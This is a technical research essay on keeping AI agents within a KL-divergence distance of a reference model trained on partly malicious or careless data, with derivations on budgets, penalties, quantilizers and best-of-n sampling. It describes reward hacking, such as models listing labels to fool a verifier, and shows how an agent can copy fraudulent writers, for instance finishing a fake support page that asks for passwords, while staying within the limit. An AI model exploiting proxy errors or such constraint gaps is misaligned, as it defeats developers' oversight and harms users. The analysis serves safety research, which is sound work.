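# Constraining agents to a reference model trained on data from untrusted sources

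## Reference models, distance limits and mixed data

An AI agent is a program that takes actions towards a goal, such as answering a question, repairing software or moving a robot's arm. Developers often limit an agent by keeping its behaviour statistically close to that of a second model trained to imitate people. This limit makes sense if the people who produced the training data behaved acceptably, but much of that data comes from strangers on the web or hired demonstrators, some of whom are malicious or careless.

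### Policies and references

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each possible action after any history. For a language model, an action is a token, a piece of text about as long as a short word, and the history is all the text so far. An episode is one complete run, such as a conversation or a task. The symbol π stands for the agent's policy, and ρ stands for the reference policy, which developers keep the agent close to.

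Developers usually build a reference model by training it on a large body of text to predict what each writer wrote next. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, treat such text as a set of expert demonstrations, an idea from imitation learning, in which a machine learns a task from recordings of someone doing it. Similarly, in robotics, *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) uses a model of how people step in to correct a robot as the reference, and the robot's policy must stay within a fixed distance of it in every state.

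An agent often begins as a copy of its reference model. Reinforcement learning then changes it. The agent acts, a program scores the result with a number called the reward, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Designers can rarely write down exactly what they want, so the reward is a proxy for it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the proxy is a model that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, it is an automated check, such as a set of tests that code must pass.

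Models trained against a proxy can learn to exploit its errors. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) describes tasks in which a model must infer a general rule from labelled examples. Trained models often listed each example's label instead of giving a rule, and the verifier accepted these answers because it checked only whether the labels were correct. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes cruder results of optimizing a reward too hard: repeated text, sudden switches of language, and mathematical reasoning that a reader can follow but that ends in an extremely incorrect answer.

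Optimising for a proxy usually helps at first, but doing it too strongly can cause harm. In *Embedded Agency*, a survey of open problems in the theory of agents, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) call one version of this problem extremal Goodhart, after the economist Charles Goodhart. The proxy and the true goal agree on ordinary behaviour, where designers compared them. Strong optimisation leads to behaviour far outside that range, where they can diverge without warning.

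Experiments show the same rise and fall. Gao and colleagues measured it in language models in 2023. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026), they found that true reward first grew like the square root of the divergence from the reference, then stalled or declined beyond some point. A toy problem in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) shows the same pattern. Its proxy overrates some low-quality outputs that are rare in the reference. As optimisation strengthens, true reward climbs from 0.31 to about 0.67, then drops to 0.40. An agent that stopped partway, still fairly near the reference, would have done best.

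### Measuring the distance

The usual measure of nearness is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For an agent π and a reference ρ it is

KL(π‖ρ) = Σ π(y) · ln( π(y) / ρ(y) ),

where the sum runs over all possible outcomes y. In words, it is the average log ratio of the agent's probabilities to the reference's, taken over what the agent actually does. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and one nat corresponds to a ratio of about 2.72. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, offer a helpful reading. Suppose an observer watches the agent and wonders whether the agent or the reference is producing the actions. The divergence is the average amount of evidence the observer gains for the right answer.

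The measure is not symmetric, and the order of the two policies matters a great deal here. In an invented example, an agent can do either a harmful act or a harmless one, and it does the harmful one half the time. The table shows what happens as the harmful act becomes rarer in the reference.

| Reference's probability of the harmful act | KL(π‖ρ), in nats | KL(ρ‖π), in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.51 | 0.37 |
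| 1% | 1.61 | 0.64 |
| 0.0001% | 6.21 | 0.69 |
| 0 | infinite | 0.69 |

KL(π‖ρ) grows without limit as the reference's probability for an action shrinks, if the agent keeps taking that action. KL(ρ‖π) stays near 0.69 because it averages over what the reference does, and the reference almost never takes that action. A limit meant to stop an agent from doing things the reference almost never does therefore has to use KL(π‖ρ), which machine-learning texts call reverse KL.

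Real agents have far more than two possible outcomes, but the two-outcome figure still applies to them. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) proves that the full divergence is the sum of the two-outcome divergence, which depends only on the total probabilities of bad and good behaviour, and terms that measure how far the agent has shifted probability among the bad outcomes and among the good ones. These other terms are never negative, so the two-outcome figure is the smallest divergence at which an agent can reach a given rate of bad behaviour. The agent's divergence equals that figure if it keeps the reference model's proportions within each group.

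Training by prediction uses the opposite direction of the KL divergence. Lambert shows that fitting a model to a dataset amounts to minimising the divergence of the data from the model, KL(data‖model). This divergence becomes very large if the model gives almost no probability to something the data contains, so training pushes the model to cover everything in the data. That is useful for prediction, but it also means that bad writing gets its share of the model's probability if there is enough of it in the data.

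### Budgets and penalties

Developers impose the limit in two ways. One is to set a budget of b nats for the whole episode and have the agent maximise expected reward subject to KL(π‖ρ) ≤ b. Aouad and colleagues call such a budget the "consensus recipe" against over-optimisation. In their model, the right budget grows only with the logarithm of the number of human comparisons used to train the proxy reward, so ten times as much preference data would support only about 2.3 more nats.

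The limit on divergence applies to a whole episode, not to each token. The divergence over an episode is the expected sum of the divergences at each step, so small amounts add up. Cohen and colleagues ran language-model experiments with limits of 10 or 20 nats per 256-token episode. Ten nats averages only about 0.04 per token, but the agent can diverge much more at some tokens than at others.

The other form is a penalty. The agent maximises

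expected reward − λ · KL(π‖ρ),

where λ is the penalty strength, the price in reward of each nat. Lambert describes this as the most popular way of restraining RLHF as of 2026, although many recent training runs for reasoning and tool use drop the penalty, as Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, notes of the Chinese models GLM-5 and Kimi K3.

The penalised problem has an exact solution, which is

π\*(y) = ρ(y) · exp( reward(y) / λ ) / Z,

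where Z is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to one. The argument takes two lines. Substituting this definition of π\* shows that, for any policy π, the penalised objective equals λ·ln Z − λ·KL(π‖π\*). The first term does not depend on π, and the second is at its best, zero, only when π is the same as π\*. Lambert calls the result a reward-tilted reference: multiply the probability of each outcome by a factor that grows with its reward, then rescale.

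In the earlier invented case, the reference does the harmful act 1% of the time. If a faulty proxy gives that act a reward of 1 and the harmless act 0, the best policy does the harmful act 2.7% of the time with λ = 1, 60% with λ = 0.2, and 99.6% with λ = 0.1. An outcome with probability zero in the reference keeps probability zero at any λ. The formula uses only each outcome's reference probability and reward, so it does not account for why an outcome was in the reference or who put it there.

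Whenever a divergence budget constrains the agent, a penalty with some value of λ leads to the same policy. According to Lambert, the first work on training language models from human preferences set a target divergence and used a controller that raised the penalty when divergence was above the target and lowered it when divergence was below. A fixed penalty also implies a budget. For an agent that starts at the reference and earns a reward of 1 for passing a check and 0 otherwise, Moya and colleagues show that under idealised training the divergence never exceeds (1 − p)/λ, where p is the initial pass rate. With λ = 0.1 and a pass rate of one half, the limit is 5 nats.

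### What the limit takes for granted

The safety argument is that careful people almost never do certain things, so a model of careful people gives those things tiny probabilities, and an agent allowed to move only a modest distance from that model cannot make them common. Writers on the subject often assume this conclusion by calling the reference model "trusted". *Fast Rates in $\alpha$-Potential Games via Regularized Mirror Descent* (2026), for example, describes the penalty as keeping a language model "anchored to a trusted reference distribution". Cohen and colleagues use the word more carefully. They require a trusted policy to avoid the particular bad outcomes that the designers worry about, but not to be good in every respect.

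A distance limit depends heavily on even that modest sort of trust in the reference. Moya and colleagues prove that if the divergence from the reference is K nats, the probability of any fixed set of bad responses can differ from its probability under the reference by at most √(K/2). At 0.02 nats the bound is ten percentage points. At 2 nats it is 100 points, which rules out nothing. They also point out that the result limits only the change in probability, so concluding that bad responses are rare requires both a small divergence and a reference in which they were already rare.

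Performance also depends on the reference model. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) observes that when the proxy reward is poor, an agent constrained closely to a weak reference model stays weak, while loosening the constraint lets it exploit the proxy. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls KL control a "last-resort hedge" because it limits the damage from a bad proxy without repairing the proxy.

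In a second, more troubling version of the toy problem in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, the proxy's largest error falls on an output that is already common in the reference. A bounded adjustment of the reference was enough to bring true reward down to about 0.04, while proxy reward reached 0.87. Staying close to the reference protects against proxy errors on outputs that are rare in it, but does much less when the reference already includes the behaviour the agent should avoid.

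Demski and Garrabrant discuss quantilizers, agents that pick at random from the best-scoring fraction of a trusted distribution, and ask, "Where do 'trusted' distributions come from?" The question applies equally to a KL limit. They also use a heap of apples to show why a few bad items need not matter. If a large heap contains one rotten apple, an apple picked at random is very likely sound, but an optimiser does not pick at random and might end up selecting only bad apples.

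### Mixed data

Statisticians have a standard model for data that is mostly clean but partly corrupted. In 1964 Peter Huber studied how to estimate a quantity when most measurements follow a known pattern but a small fraction are gross errors of unknown form. In his model, each observation comes from the clean distribution with probability 1 − ε and from some other distribution with probability ε. The model's strength is that the other distribution can be almost anything. *Cellwise Outliers* (2026), a review of the field, calls it the Tukey–Huber contamination model.

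Applied to a reference policy, the model is

ρ = (1 − ε)τ + εν.

Here τ is the trusted policy, the behaviour of the careful and well-meaning writers alone. The contaminating policy ν is the behaviour of everyone else, and the contamination fraction ε is their share of the data. The equation is an idealisation because it assumes the trained model reproduces the proportions in its data exactly. But it adds a second possible explanation for the 1% in the invented example. A reference can give a harmful act a probability of 1% because every writer does it one time in a hundred, or because one writer in a hundred always does it and the rest never do.

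Those two situations call for two versions of the model. In contamination by writer, a single writer, chosen at random at the start of the episode and trusted with probability 1 − ε, produces the whole episode. This version suits malicious writers. A fraudster who publishes a fake technical-support page writes every paragraph towards the same end, from the friendly greeting to the request for a password. Among agent demonstrations, the equivalent is a contractor who records office tasks for a training set and copies customer records to a private account throughout the session. If such an episode begins badly, the rest will probably be bad too.

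In contamination by step, each action independently comes from ν with probability ε. This fits careless mistakes, as when someone writing a sound programming tutorial mistypes one command and gets the next ten right, or someone steering a robot arm to show it how to stack cups knocks one over and then carries on properly. Sriraman and colleagues use this version for their noisy expert, and they mention typos, minor errors and inconsistencies in human text as causes of the noise.

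Statistics has the same pair of models. If each row of a table holds one person's measurements, casewise contamination spoils entire rows and cellwise contamination spoils scattered entries. At the same ε, cellwise contamination can affect far more rows. *Challenges of cellwise outliers* (2023) gives the example of a table with 15 entries per row, where spoiling 5% of the entries at random leaves more than half the rows with at least one bad entry. For an agent, the rows are episodes, which can be long. If each of 100 steps independently has a 1% chance of going wrong, about 63% of episodes contain a mistake, whereas contamination by writer at the same 1% leaves 99% of episodes untouched.

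Slips of this kind also make learning harder. Sriraman and colleagues prove that if a learner has only recordings of the noisy expert, the number it needs to match the clean expert grows exponentially with episode length once ε exceeds roughly one over that length. This holds even if the learner knows both ε and ν.

Real data doesn't fit either version neatly. A malicious writer may behave well for a long time before doing anything wrong, and a careless one may repeat the same mistake on every page because nobody pointed it out. The statistical literature therefore also includes mixed models. The difference between the two pure cases still matters for an agent that reads its own history, because the text so far is evidence about who is writing if contamination is by writer, whereas one slip doesn't change the chance of another if contamination is by step.

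Suppose τ has every property that a safety argument could need from a reference, and ν has none of them. An agent that stays within b nats of τ inherits definite properties from the people it imitates. But developers' reference is the mixture (1 − ε)τ + εν, so the question is how much of this the agent still inherits if it stays within b nats of the mixture instead.

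## What a distance limit to a mixed reference permits

If the distance limit is ln(1/ε) nats or more, the agent can copy the contaminating writers all the time and need not inherit anything from the trusted ones. Under a smaller limit it can still copy the contaminating writers part of the time, and that fraction shrinks only slowly as the data gets cleaner. Both results assume that the reference is exactly the mixture (1 − ε)τ + εν. Formulas and figures below without a named source are original calculations from the definitions.

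### The price of copying the bad writers

The mixture gives every outcome y a probability of at least ε·ν(y), because the other term, (1 − ε)τ(y), cannot be negative. The ratio ν(y)/ρ(y) is therefore never more than 1/ε, and averaging its logarithm gives

KL(ν‖ρ) ≤ ln(1/ε).

An agent that behaves exactly like a contaminating writer through a whole episode is at most 4.6 nats from the mixed reference if bad writers produced one episode in a hundred, 6.9 nats at one in a thousand, and 13.8 nats at one in a million. A limit of 10 nats, the smaller of the two that Cohen and colleagues used, therefore permits this behavior whenever bad writers produced more than about one episode in 22,000.

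An agent that copies the bad writers is the full ln(1/ε) from the mixture only if the trusted writers never produce anything that the bad writers produce. An agent that copies a fraudster whose pages mostly resemble honest pages is closer. The distance does not depend on how harmful ν is. If the trusted policy gives a harmful act a probability of exactly zero, an agent that does it is infinitely far from τ but may be only 6.9 nats from the mixture.

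Imitating a writer in the training data requires little divergence from the reference model compared with producing text that nobody wrote. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) searched for token strings that a reward model scores highly. The best string they found was so unlike ordinary text that the language model Llama 2-chat gave it a log-probability of about −1,340. An agent that used this string in only 1% of its responses would diverge from Llama 2-chat by 13.35 nats. For about the same divergence, an agent could imitate one writer in a million all of the time.

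An agent can also copy the bad writers in a fraction a of its episodes and the trusted writers in the rest. If the two groups' outcomes do not overlap, this costs

a · ln( a/ε ) + (1 − a) · ln( (1 − a)/(1 − ε) ).

This is the two-outcome divergence, the smallest divergence at which any agent can reach a given rate of bad behaviour. Solving for a therefore gives the highest rate that a divergence budget allows.

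| Budget for the episode | ε = 1% | ε = 0.1% | ε = one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 nats | 8% | 3.7% | 1.2% |
| 1 nat | 36% | 22% | 9.5% |
| 5 nats | 100% | 80% | 41% |
| 10 nats | 100% | 100% | 76% |

Cleaning the data helps much less than one might expect. With a limit of 1 nat, reducing contamination from one in a thousand to one in a million only lowers the permitted rate of bad behaviour from 22% to 9.5%. This is because the distance depends only on the logarithm of the contamination. Kwa and colleagues approximate the distance as a·ln(a/ε), where a is the agent's rate of bad behaviour and ε is the reference's, when a is small but still much larger than ε. Holding bad behaviour to 1% with a limit of 1 nat would require an ε of about 10⁻⁴⁶, which no filter could achieve. With a limit of 0.1 nats, about one in six million would be enough.

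Even a rare exploit can matter if the proxy reward has no upper limit. Suppose one page in a million contains an exploit that yields a proxy reward of 1,000, while ordinary work yields about 1. An agent that uses the exploit in 1% of its episodes raises its average reward from 1 to about 11, at a divergence of only 0.08 nats. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the reward under the reference is heavy-tailed, meaning that very large values are not exponentially rare, then some policy achieves an arbitrarily high average reward at an arbitrarily small divergence. They also suspect that an agent with a fixed divergence limit would tend to make its exploits more severe, since that raises reward without increasing the divergence.

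This extreme case may not apply to current reward models. Kwa and colleagues used an open-source reward model to score 16,000 responses from a chat model, and the rewards looked roughly normal, which suggests light tails. They note that a bounded reward also rules out the problem.

### Bad writers and bad steps

When contamination is by writer, an agent can behave badly for a whole episode at a total distance of ln(1/ε) from the reference. Most of that distance comes from the first unmistakably bad action. After that action, the history points to a bad writer, so the reference gives further bad actions a high probability and they add little distance. Cohen and colleagues describe a similar pattern, in which an agent's switch to a simple behaviour adds distance at the start and continuing that behaviour adds very little.

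When contamination is by step, each bad action adds the same distance from the reference, however many came before it. At ε = 1%, a run of 100 bad actions puts the agent 460 nats from the reference, compared with 4.6 nats if contamination is by writer. A limit of 4.6 nats therefore lets the agent be malicious throughout the episode if contamination is by writer. If it is by step, the agent can average only about five bad actions in a hundred, compared with one for the reference itself.

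Contamination by step looks much less reassuring if a single bad action is enough to do the damage. An agent can guarantee an event while staying as close as possible to the reference by following the reference conditioned on that event, which puts it at a distance of −ln ρ(event). Over 100 steps at ε = 1%, 63% of the reference's episodes already contain a slip, so an agent can guarantee at least one at a distance of 0.46 nats. Guaranteeing a slip at one chosen step, such as when the agent types an account number, again requires 4.6 nats. If the reference's data is full of careless mistakes, an agent must therefore move far from the reference to misbehave persistently, but not to make a single well-placed error.

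### When a penalty lets the bad writers take over

An agent trained with a penalty has no fixed budget, so the outcome depends on what the proxy reward offers. The best policy multiplies each outcome's reference probability by exp(reward/λ). Suppose that everything the contaminating writers produce earns Δ more proxy reward than everything the trusted writers produce. The odds that the agent behaves badly are then

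( ε/(1 − ε) ) · exp( Δ/λ ),

and the bad component has more than half the probability once

Δ > λ · ln( (1 − ε)/ε ).

With λ = 0.1, the threshold is a reward advantage of 0.69 at ε = 0.1%, and 1.38 at one in a million. Bad behaviour rises fairly abruptly around the threshold. At ε = 0.1%, it occurs 13% of the time with an advantage of 0.5, 52% with 0.7, and 89% with 0.9. A developer who tests an agent on tasks where cheating has a small reward advantage may see hardly any cheating, then deploy the agent on tasks where the advantage is slightly larger and cheating is common.

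Rewards normally vary within each group of writers, so comparing the groups' average rewards is a mistake. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) gives the value of the best policy as λ·ln E[exp(reward/λ)], averaged over the reference. Applying this expression to ν and τ separately gives each group a score, and the difference between the scores replaces Δ. Each score lies between the group's average reward and its highest reward, and moves towards the highest as λ shrinks. A group of mostly incompetent writers can therefore win because of one trick that the proxy greatly overrates. Similarly, excellent work by a few trusted writers affects their group's score more than their colleagues' average work does.

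As the penalty disappears, the share of bad writers stops mattering. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) notes that the best policy in this limit maximises reward over everything the reference can produce. The agent would produce the output the proxy scores highest, even if it came from one writer in a billion.

A budget that constrains the agent acts like a penalty, and *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (2026) identifies the penalty's strength as the one at which the agent exactly uses up the budget. If the agent discovers a very profitable exploit, the divergence grows under a fixed penalty, whereas under a budget it stays the same and the effective penalty strength λ rises. Cohen and colleagues chose a budget partly because a fixed penalty in their attempts became "swamped and ignored" once the agent found a good enough strategy.

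### Quantilizers

A KL limit applies only to an average, so an agent can make a few outcomes hundreds of times more likely as long as it doesn't do so too often. A ratio cap limits how much more likely the agent can make each outcome. The best-known agent with such a cap is the quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed in a 2016 workshop paper while at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

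A quantilizer starts from a base distribution ρ over actions, such as a set of actions weighted by how likely a person is to take them. It ranks the actions by proxy reward, keeps the top fraction q of the base distribution's probability, and picks at random from what is left. An action y above the cut-off gets probability ρ(y)/q, an action below it gets zero, and the action at the cut-off gets whatever probability remains. With q = 1, the quantilizer imitates the base distribution. As q approaches zero, it chooses the highest-scoring action that the base distribution could produce.

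No action becomes more than 1/q times likelier than it was in the base. So for any hidden cost that is never negative,

average cost under the quantilizer ≤ (average cost under the base)/q.

MIRI's *New paper*, an announcement of Taylor's work, gives the bound as ten times the base distribution's cost for an agent that picks from the top 10% of actions, and a hundred times for one that picks from the top 1%. The designers need to believe that the base distribution incurs little of the hidden cost, but they don't have to know what that cost is.

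Quantilizing is also the best use of a ratio cap. If an agent may not raise any action's probability above 1/q times its base value, it earns the most proxy reward by raising the highest-scoring actions to the cap until it has no probability left to assign, as a quantilizer does. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) restates Taylor's theorems as a guarantee about true performance. If hidden costs average at most k under the demonstrations, a quantilizer's true performance is at least its expected proxy reward minus k/q. Any other policy with the same largest ratio does no better than this guarantee under some hidden cost consistent with the demonstrations, namely one that falls entirely on the action whose probability the policy raised the most. A policy that takes even one action absent from the demonstrations has no lower limit on its true performance.

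These theorems require the hidden part of the reward to be a cost, or at least to have an upper limit. Suppose some demonstrators made very good decisions whose benefits the proxy doesn't measure, and others made disastrous ones. The average outcome can be acceptable even if the top fraction by proxy reward includes only the disasters. Carey proves that if hidden rewards have no limit in either direction, only plain imitation has any guarantee. If hidden losses have a limit but hidden gains do not, the best guarantee comes either from imitation or from maximising the proxy outright.

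Carey also tried quantilizers on three simulated tasks with faulty proxies. In one, a hopping robot earned proxy reward for leaning forward, although the real aim was to keep moving without falling. In another, a pinball player could score indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers. In all three tasks, quantilizers achieved better true scores than agents that maximised the proxy. A quantilizer that copied the top 1% of demonstrations also clearly beat imitation at hopping, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation at pinball and at driving a car up a hill. Of the three tasks, the theoretical guarantee applied only to pinball. The experiments tested faulty rewards using demonstrations from people who were trying to play, so they are weak evidence about demonstrators who are trying to do harm.

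The guarantee also applies to a decision as a whole. If an agent instead quantilizes separately at each step, the ratios multiply, and ten steps at q = 10% could make one particular sequence ten billion times as likely. MIRI's announcement mentions poor behaviour in repeated games among the problems Taylor left open.

### Quantilizing a contaminated base

Carey requires the hidden costs of the demonstrations to average no more than k, reasoning that a good teacher may leave something out of the explicit reward but must then demonstrate it properly. A mixture can still satisfy this condition, but with a larger k. If the trusted writers incur no hidden cost and a fraction ε of episodes are bad, each with a hidden cost of L, the average is εL and the quantilizer's bound becomes εL/q.

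In the worst case, the proxy ranks every bad episode above every good one. If a fraction ε of episodes are bad, a quantilizer that samples from the top fraction q then behaves badly with probability ε/q, or always if ε ≥ q. At ε = 0.1%, an agent that picks from the top 1% behaves badly 10% of the time, and one that picks from the top 0.1% always does. Greater selectivity improves proxy reward but proportionally increases the chance that the agent imitates the bad writers.

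Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, found a similar result for an agent whose reward signal is wrong in some states of the world. Their agent explores every state, picks one at random from those whose observed reward exceeds a threshold, and stays there. If at most 0.1% of states are corrupt and high rewards are common elsewhere, it loses no more than about 6% of the achievable reward. Under the same conditions, two agents with more conventional designs lose nearly all of it. However, the bound becomes uninformative once there are enough corrupt states to fill the set above the threshold.

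They also give an example in which the result depends on whether the agent randomizes over actions or over states. One action leads to an honest state, and many actions lead to the same corrupt state, whose observed reward is slightly higher. An agent that chooses randomly among actions, with a preference for higher reward, almost always ends up in the corrupt state. A quantilizer that picks among states ends up there only half the time. A reference policy has a similar weakness, because ε is a share of the text rather than of the people who wrote it. A spammer who publishes the same page a thousand times counts as a thousand writers if nobody removes the duplicates.

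### Best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n sampling, a simpler and widely used method, has nearly the same effect as a ratio cap. It draws n responses from the reference and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) derives the probability of each response exactly. If a draw from the reference scores no higher than a given response with probability F, and strictly lower with probability F⁻, then best-of-n sampling returns that response with probability Fⁿ − (F⁻)ⁿ. Since F − F⁻ is the response's own probability under the reference, this is at most n times that probability.

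Bad behaviour can win only if at least one of the n draws is bad, so its probability is at most

1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ ≤ nε.

At ε = 0.1%, best-of-100 behaves badly at most 9.5% of the time, slightly better than the quantilizer's limit of 10%. The gap widens with more contamination. At ε = 1%, a quantilizer that picks from the top 1% may behave badly every time, while best-of-100 does so at most 63% of the time, because the rest of the time none of its 100 draws is bad.

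Best-of-n also shows a problem with using KL divergence to measure safety. Researchers had commonly taken the divergence of best-of-n to be ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is 3.6 nats for n = 100. Beirami and colleagues prove that this formula gives only an upper limit. With two equally likely responses, the divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, however large n is. Researchers also commonly compare training methods by plotting reward against divergence, but if the reference is mixed, two agents at the same point on the plot can carry very different risks. At ε = 0.1%, best-of-100 behaves badly at most 9.5% of the time, while an agent trained with a budget of 3.6 nats may do so up to 62% of the time.

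### Comparing the limits

A quantilizer with q = 1% is a convenient basis for comparing limits. It makes every action it can take 100 times as likely as the base does, so its KL divergence from the base is ln 100, or 4.6 nats. For each kind of limit, the table gives the highest probability of bad behaviour allowed when the limit is set at the level this quantilizer reaches. The table also includes two other measures, chi-squared divergence and total variation.

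| Limit | ε = 1% | ε = 0.1% | ε = one in a million | ε = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio at most 100 | 100% | 10% | 0.01% | 0 |
| Chi-squared at most 99 | 100% | 32% | 1% | 0 |
| KL at most 4.6 nats | 100% | 75% | 38% | 0 |
| Total variation at most 0.99 | 100% | 99.1% | 99% | 99% |

At ε = 0.1%, a ratio cap and a KL budget of the same size permit bad behaviour with probabilities of 10% and 75%, respectively. Under the KL budget, the agent can make bad behaviour about 750 times likelier because making good behaviour less likely offsets part of the resulting KL divergence. The ratio cap does not allow this offset. Cleaner data also brings a proportional benefit under the ratio cap, since a thousandfold reduction in ε reduces the permitted probability of bad behaviour a thousandfold.

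The chi-squared divergence is the average, over the agent's actions, of the ratio of the agent's probability to the reference's, minus one. KL averages the logarithm of that ratio, so chi-squared penalizes large increases in probability more heavily. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) compared the two in five environments where agents can exploit a faulty reward, and the agent often earned a higher true reward with chi-squared. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) applies a chi-squared penalty to choosing among sampled responses, with guarantees that depend on how well the reference covers good responses. A mixed reference may cover both good and bad responses well, and its coverage of the bad ones matters more for safety.

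Total variation is the largest difference between two policies in the probability of any set of outcomes. It is much weaker than the other measures because it doesn't account for how rare an outcome was under the reference. If the reference behaves badly at rate ε and the limit is δ, the agent can reach a rate of ε + δ, so even a perfectly clean reference allows δ. Cohen and colleagues prove that under a total variation limit, the only actions that become more likely than in the reference are those that maximise the proxy. This holds even when the reference is a perfect copy of a trusted policy, and it is a problem if those are the actions designers fear. With a contaminated reference, a KL limit still guarantees that outcomes impossible under the reference stay impossible, but this rules out fewer outcomes because anything a bad writer might do is now possible.

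However, a ratio cap also has a drawback. If the base gives an excellent solution a probability of one in a million, a quantilizer can't concentrate on it, whereas a KL budget of 10 nats can let an agent produce it about three-quarters of the time. The calculation is the same whether the rare outcome is a fraud or a good idea. Developers who want an agent to surpass its demonstrators need it to make rare outcomes common, which probably explains some of the appeal of KL limits.

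### When the limit does protect

A KL budget protects against the bad writers when it is well below ln(1/ε). A convenient upper bound on the rate of bad behaviour is

(b + ln 2) / ln(1/ε),

although this is too pessimistic for very small budgets. To hold bad behaviour to 1% at ε = 0.1%, the exact formula gives a budget of 0.014 nats for the whole episode. That is hundreds of times below the 10 and 20 nats that Cohen and colleagues used, and so small a budget would leave an agent little room to improve at anything.

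Developers also tend to face pressure to enlarge the budget. In the model of Aouad and colleagues, ten times as much preference data justifies a budget 2.3 nats larger. Copying writers who are ten times rarer in the reference data takes the same 2.3 extra nats. Developers who enlarge the budget as their reward model improves would therefore have to make the bad writers ten times rarer with each tenfold increase in preference data, just to keep full copying of those writers equally far beyond the budget.

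A penalty protects against the bad component if the proxy reward gained by switching to that component is always smaller than the added penalty. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, the bad component cannot take over as long as λ is above 1/ln((1 − ε)/ε), which is 0.145 at ε = 0.1% and 0.072 at one in a million. This calculation requires at least an upper limit on ε, and an attacker has good reason to make ε hard to estimate.

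The more common protection is probably that most bad behaviour earns no extra proxy reward. If the two groups' outputs earn equal proxy reward, Δ is zero and tilting leaves the odds at ε/(1 − ε) for any λ. If bad work scores lower, optimisation makes it less likely. With λ = 0.1, a disadvantage of 0.3 cuts the odds by a factor of 20. Careless writing often scores lower, since code with mistakes tends to fail its tests, but malicious writing may score just as well or better, particularly if the writer knows roughly what the proxy rewards. A program with a back door can pass every test, and a human judge may prefer a confident false answer to a hesitant true one.

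Kwa and colleagues prove a positive result under a similar condition. If errors in the proxy are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and true quality has no upper limit, then loosening the penalty makes true quality grow without limit. They add that independence seems to fail in practice. A writer who studies the proxy and tailors harmful text to its mistakes deliberately breaks that independence.

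### The price of removing the contamination

An agent can also move in the good direction, by dropping the contaminating component and behaving like τ. This is remarkably cheap at the start of an episode. The mixture gives every outcome at least (1 − ε) times its trusted probability, so

KL(τ‖ρ) ≤ −ln(1 − ε),

which is roughly ε. At one bad writer in a thousand, the cost is 0.001 nats, and practically any budget covers it. If an agent with a reasonable budget keeps behaving badly, the distance limit is not what prevents it from stopping. More likely the proxy favours the bad behaviour, or has no preference.

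The penalised objective gives a measure of that attraction, because any policy scores below the best policy by λ times its divergence from the best policy. In the earlier case, an advantage of 0.9 led to bad behaviour 89% of the time at λ = 0.1. An agent that stopped the bad behaviour entirely, and kept its other behaviour in the same proportions, would score about 0.22 lower. Continued training would push the agent back towards the bad behaviour unless somebody changed the reward.

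If the episode has already gone wrong, an agent may have to move further from the reference to behave like the trusted writers. Let the posterior weight ε_h be the probability, given history h, that a contaminating writer is producing the text. The distance required from that point is up to −ln(1 − ε_h), which is 0.7 nats at a weight of one half, 2.3 nats at 90% and 4.6 nats at 99%. For example, a user might paste in the first half of a fake technical-support page and ask an agent to finish it. The reference was trained on pages like this, so it gives most of its probability to an ending that requests the reader's password. An agent that writes something honest instead has to move far from the reference.

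With a penalty, the honest ending is likelier than the dishonest one only if its proxy reward is higher by more than λ·ln(ε_h/(1 − ε_h)). When the weight ε_h is 99% and λ = 0.1, that threshold is 0.46. If the proxy gives both endings the same reward, the agent still asks for the password 99% of the time.

The effect of a distance limit depends heavily on whether it applies to an average over prompts or to each context separately. Beirami and colleagues define a divergence averaged over prompts, so the correction adds very little if the context is rare. If one prompt in a thousand is of this kind, switching to fully honest behaviour on it adds 0.0046 nats. A limit on each context is stricter. An agent that must stay within 1 nat of the reference after this history can raise the probability of the honest ending from 1% to only about 36%, so it must continue the fraud at least 64% of the time.

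## How context changes the weight of the bad writers

The contamination fraction ε is the bad writers' weight before an episode begins. Once there is some text, the reference model's predictions depend on the bad writers' posterior weight given that text, ε_h, which can be close to 1 even if ε is one in a million. Formulas and figures without a named source are original calculations.

### The posterior weight

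Suppose contamination is by writer. A trusted writer produces the history h with probability (1 − ε)·τ(h), and a bad one does so with probability ε·ν(h). Dividing the second by the first gives Bayes' rule in odds form:

ε_h / (1 − ε_h) = ( ε / (1 − ε) ) · ( ν(h) / τ(h) ).

In words, the odds of a bad writer are the starting odds multiplied by how many times likelier the history is from a bad writer than from a trusted one. The reference's prediction for the next action y is then

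ρ(y | h) = (1 − ε_h)·τ(y | h) + ε_h·ν(y | h),

which is the original mixture with ε_h in place of ε.

For example, if ε = 10⁻⁴ and a bad writer is three times as likely as a good one to write each sentence in the history, the weight of the bad writers is only 2.4% after five sentences, but 40% after eight, about 86% after ten and 99.9% after fifteen. None of these sentences has to be harmful. A vague greeting, a claim of urgency and a slightly wrong company name might each be three times as common on fraudulent pages as on honest ones.

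On a logarithmic scale, each sentence adds ln 3, or 1.1 nats, of evidence, and the two kinds of writer are equally likely once the total reaches about ln(1/ε), here 9.2 nats. An agent would need at most that much divergence from the reference to copy the bad writers from the start of an episode. If the user's text has already supplied the evidence, the agent can behave badly while staying very close to the reference, because a KL budget covers only text that the agent writes.

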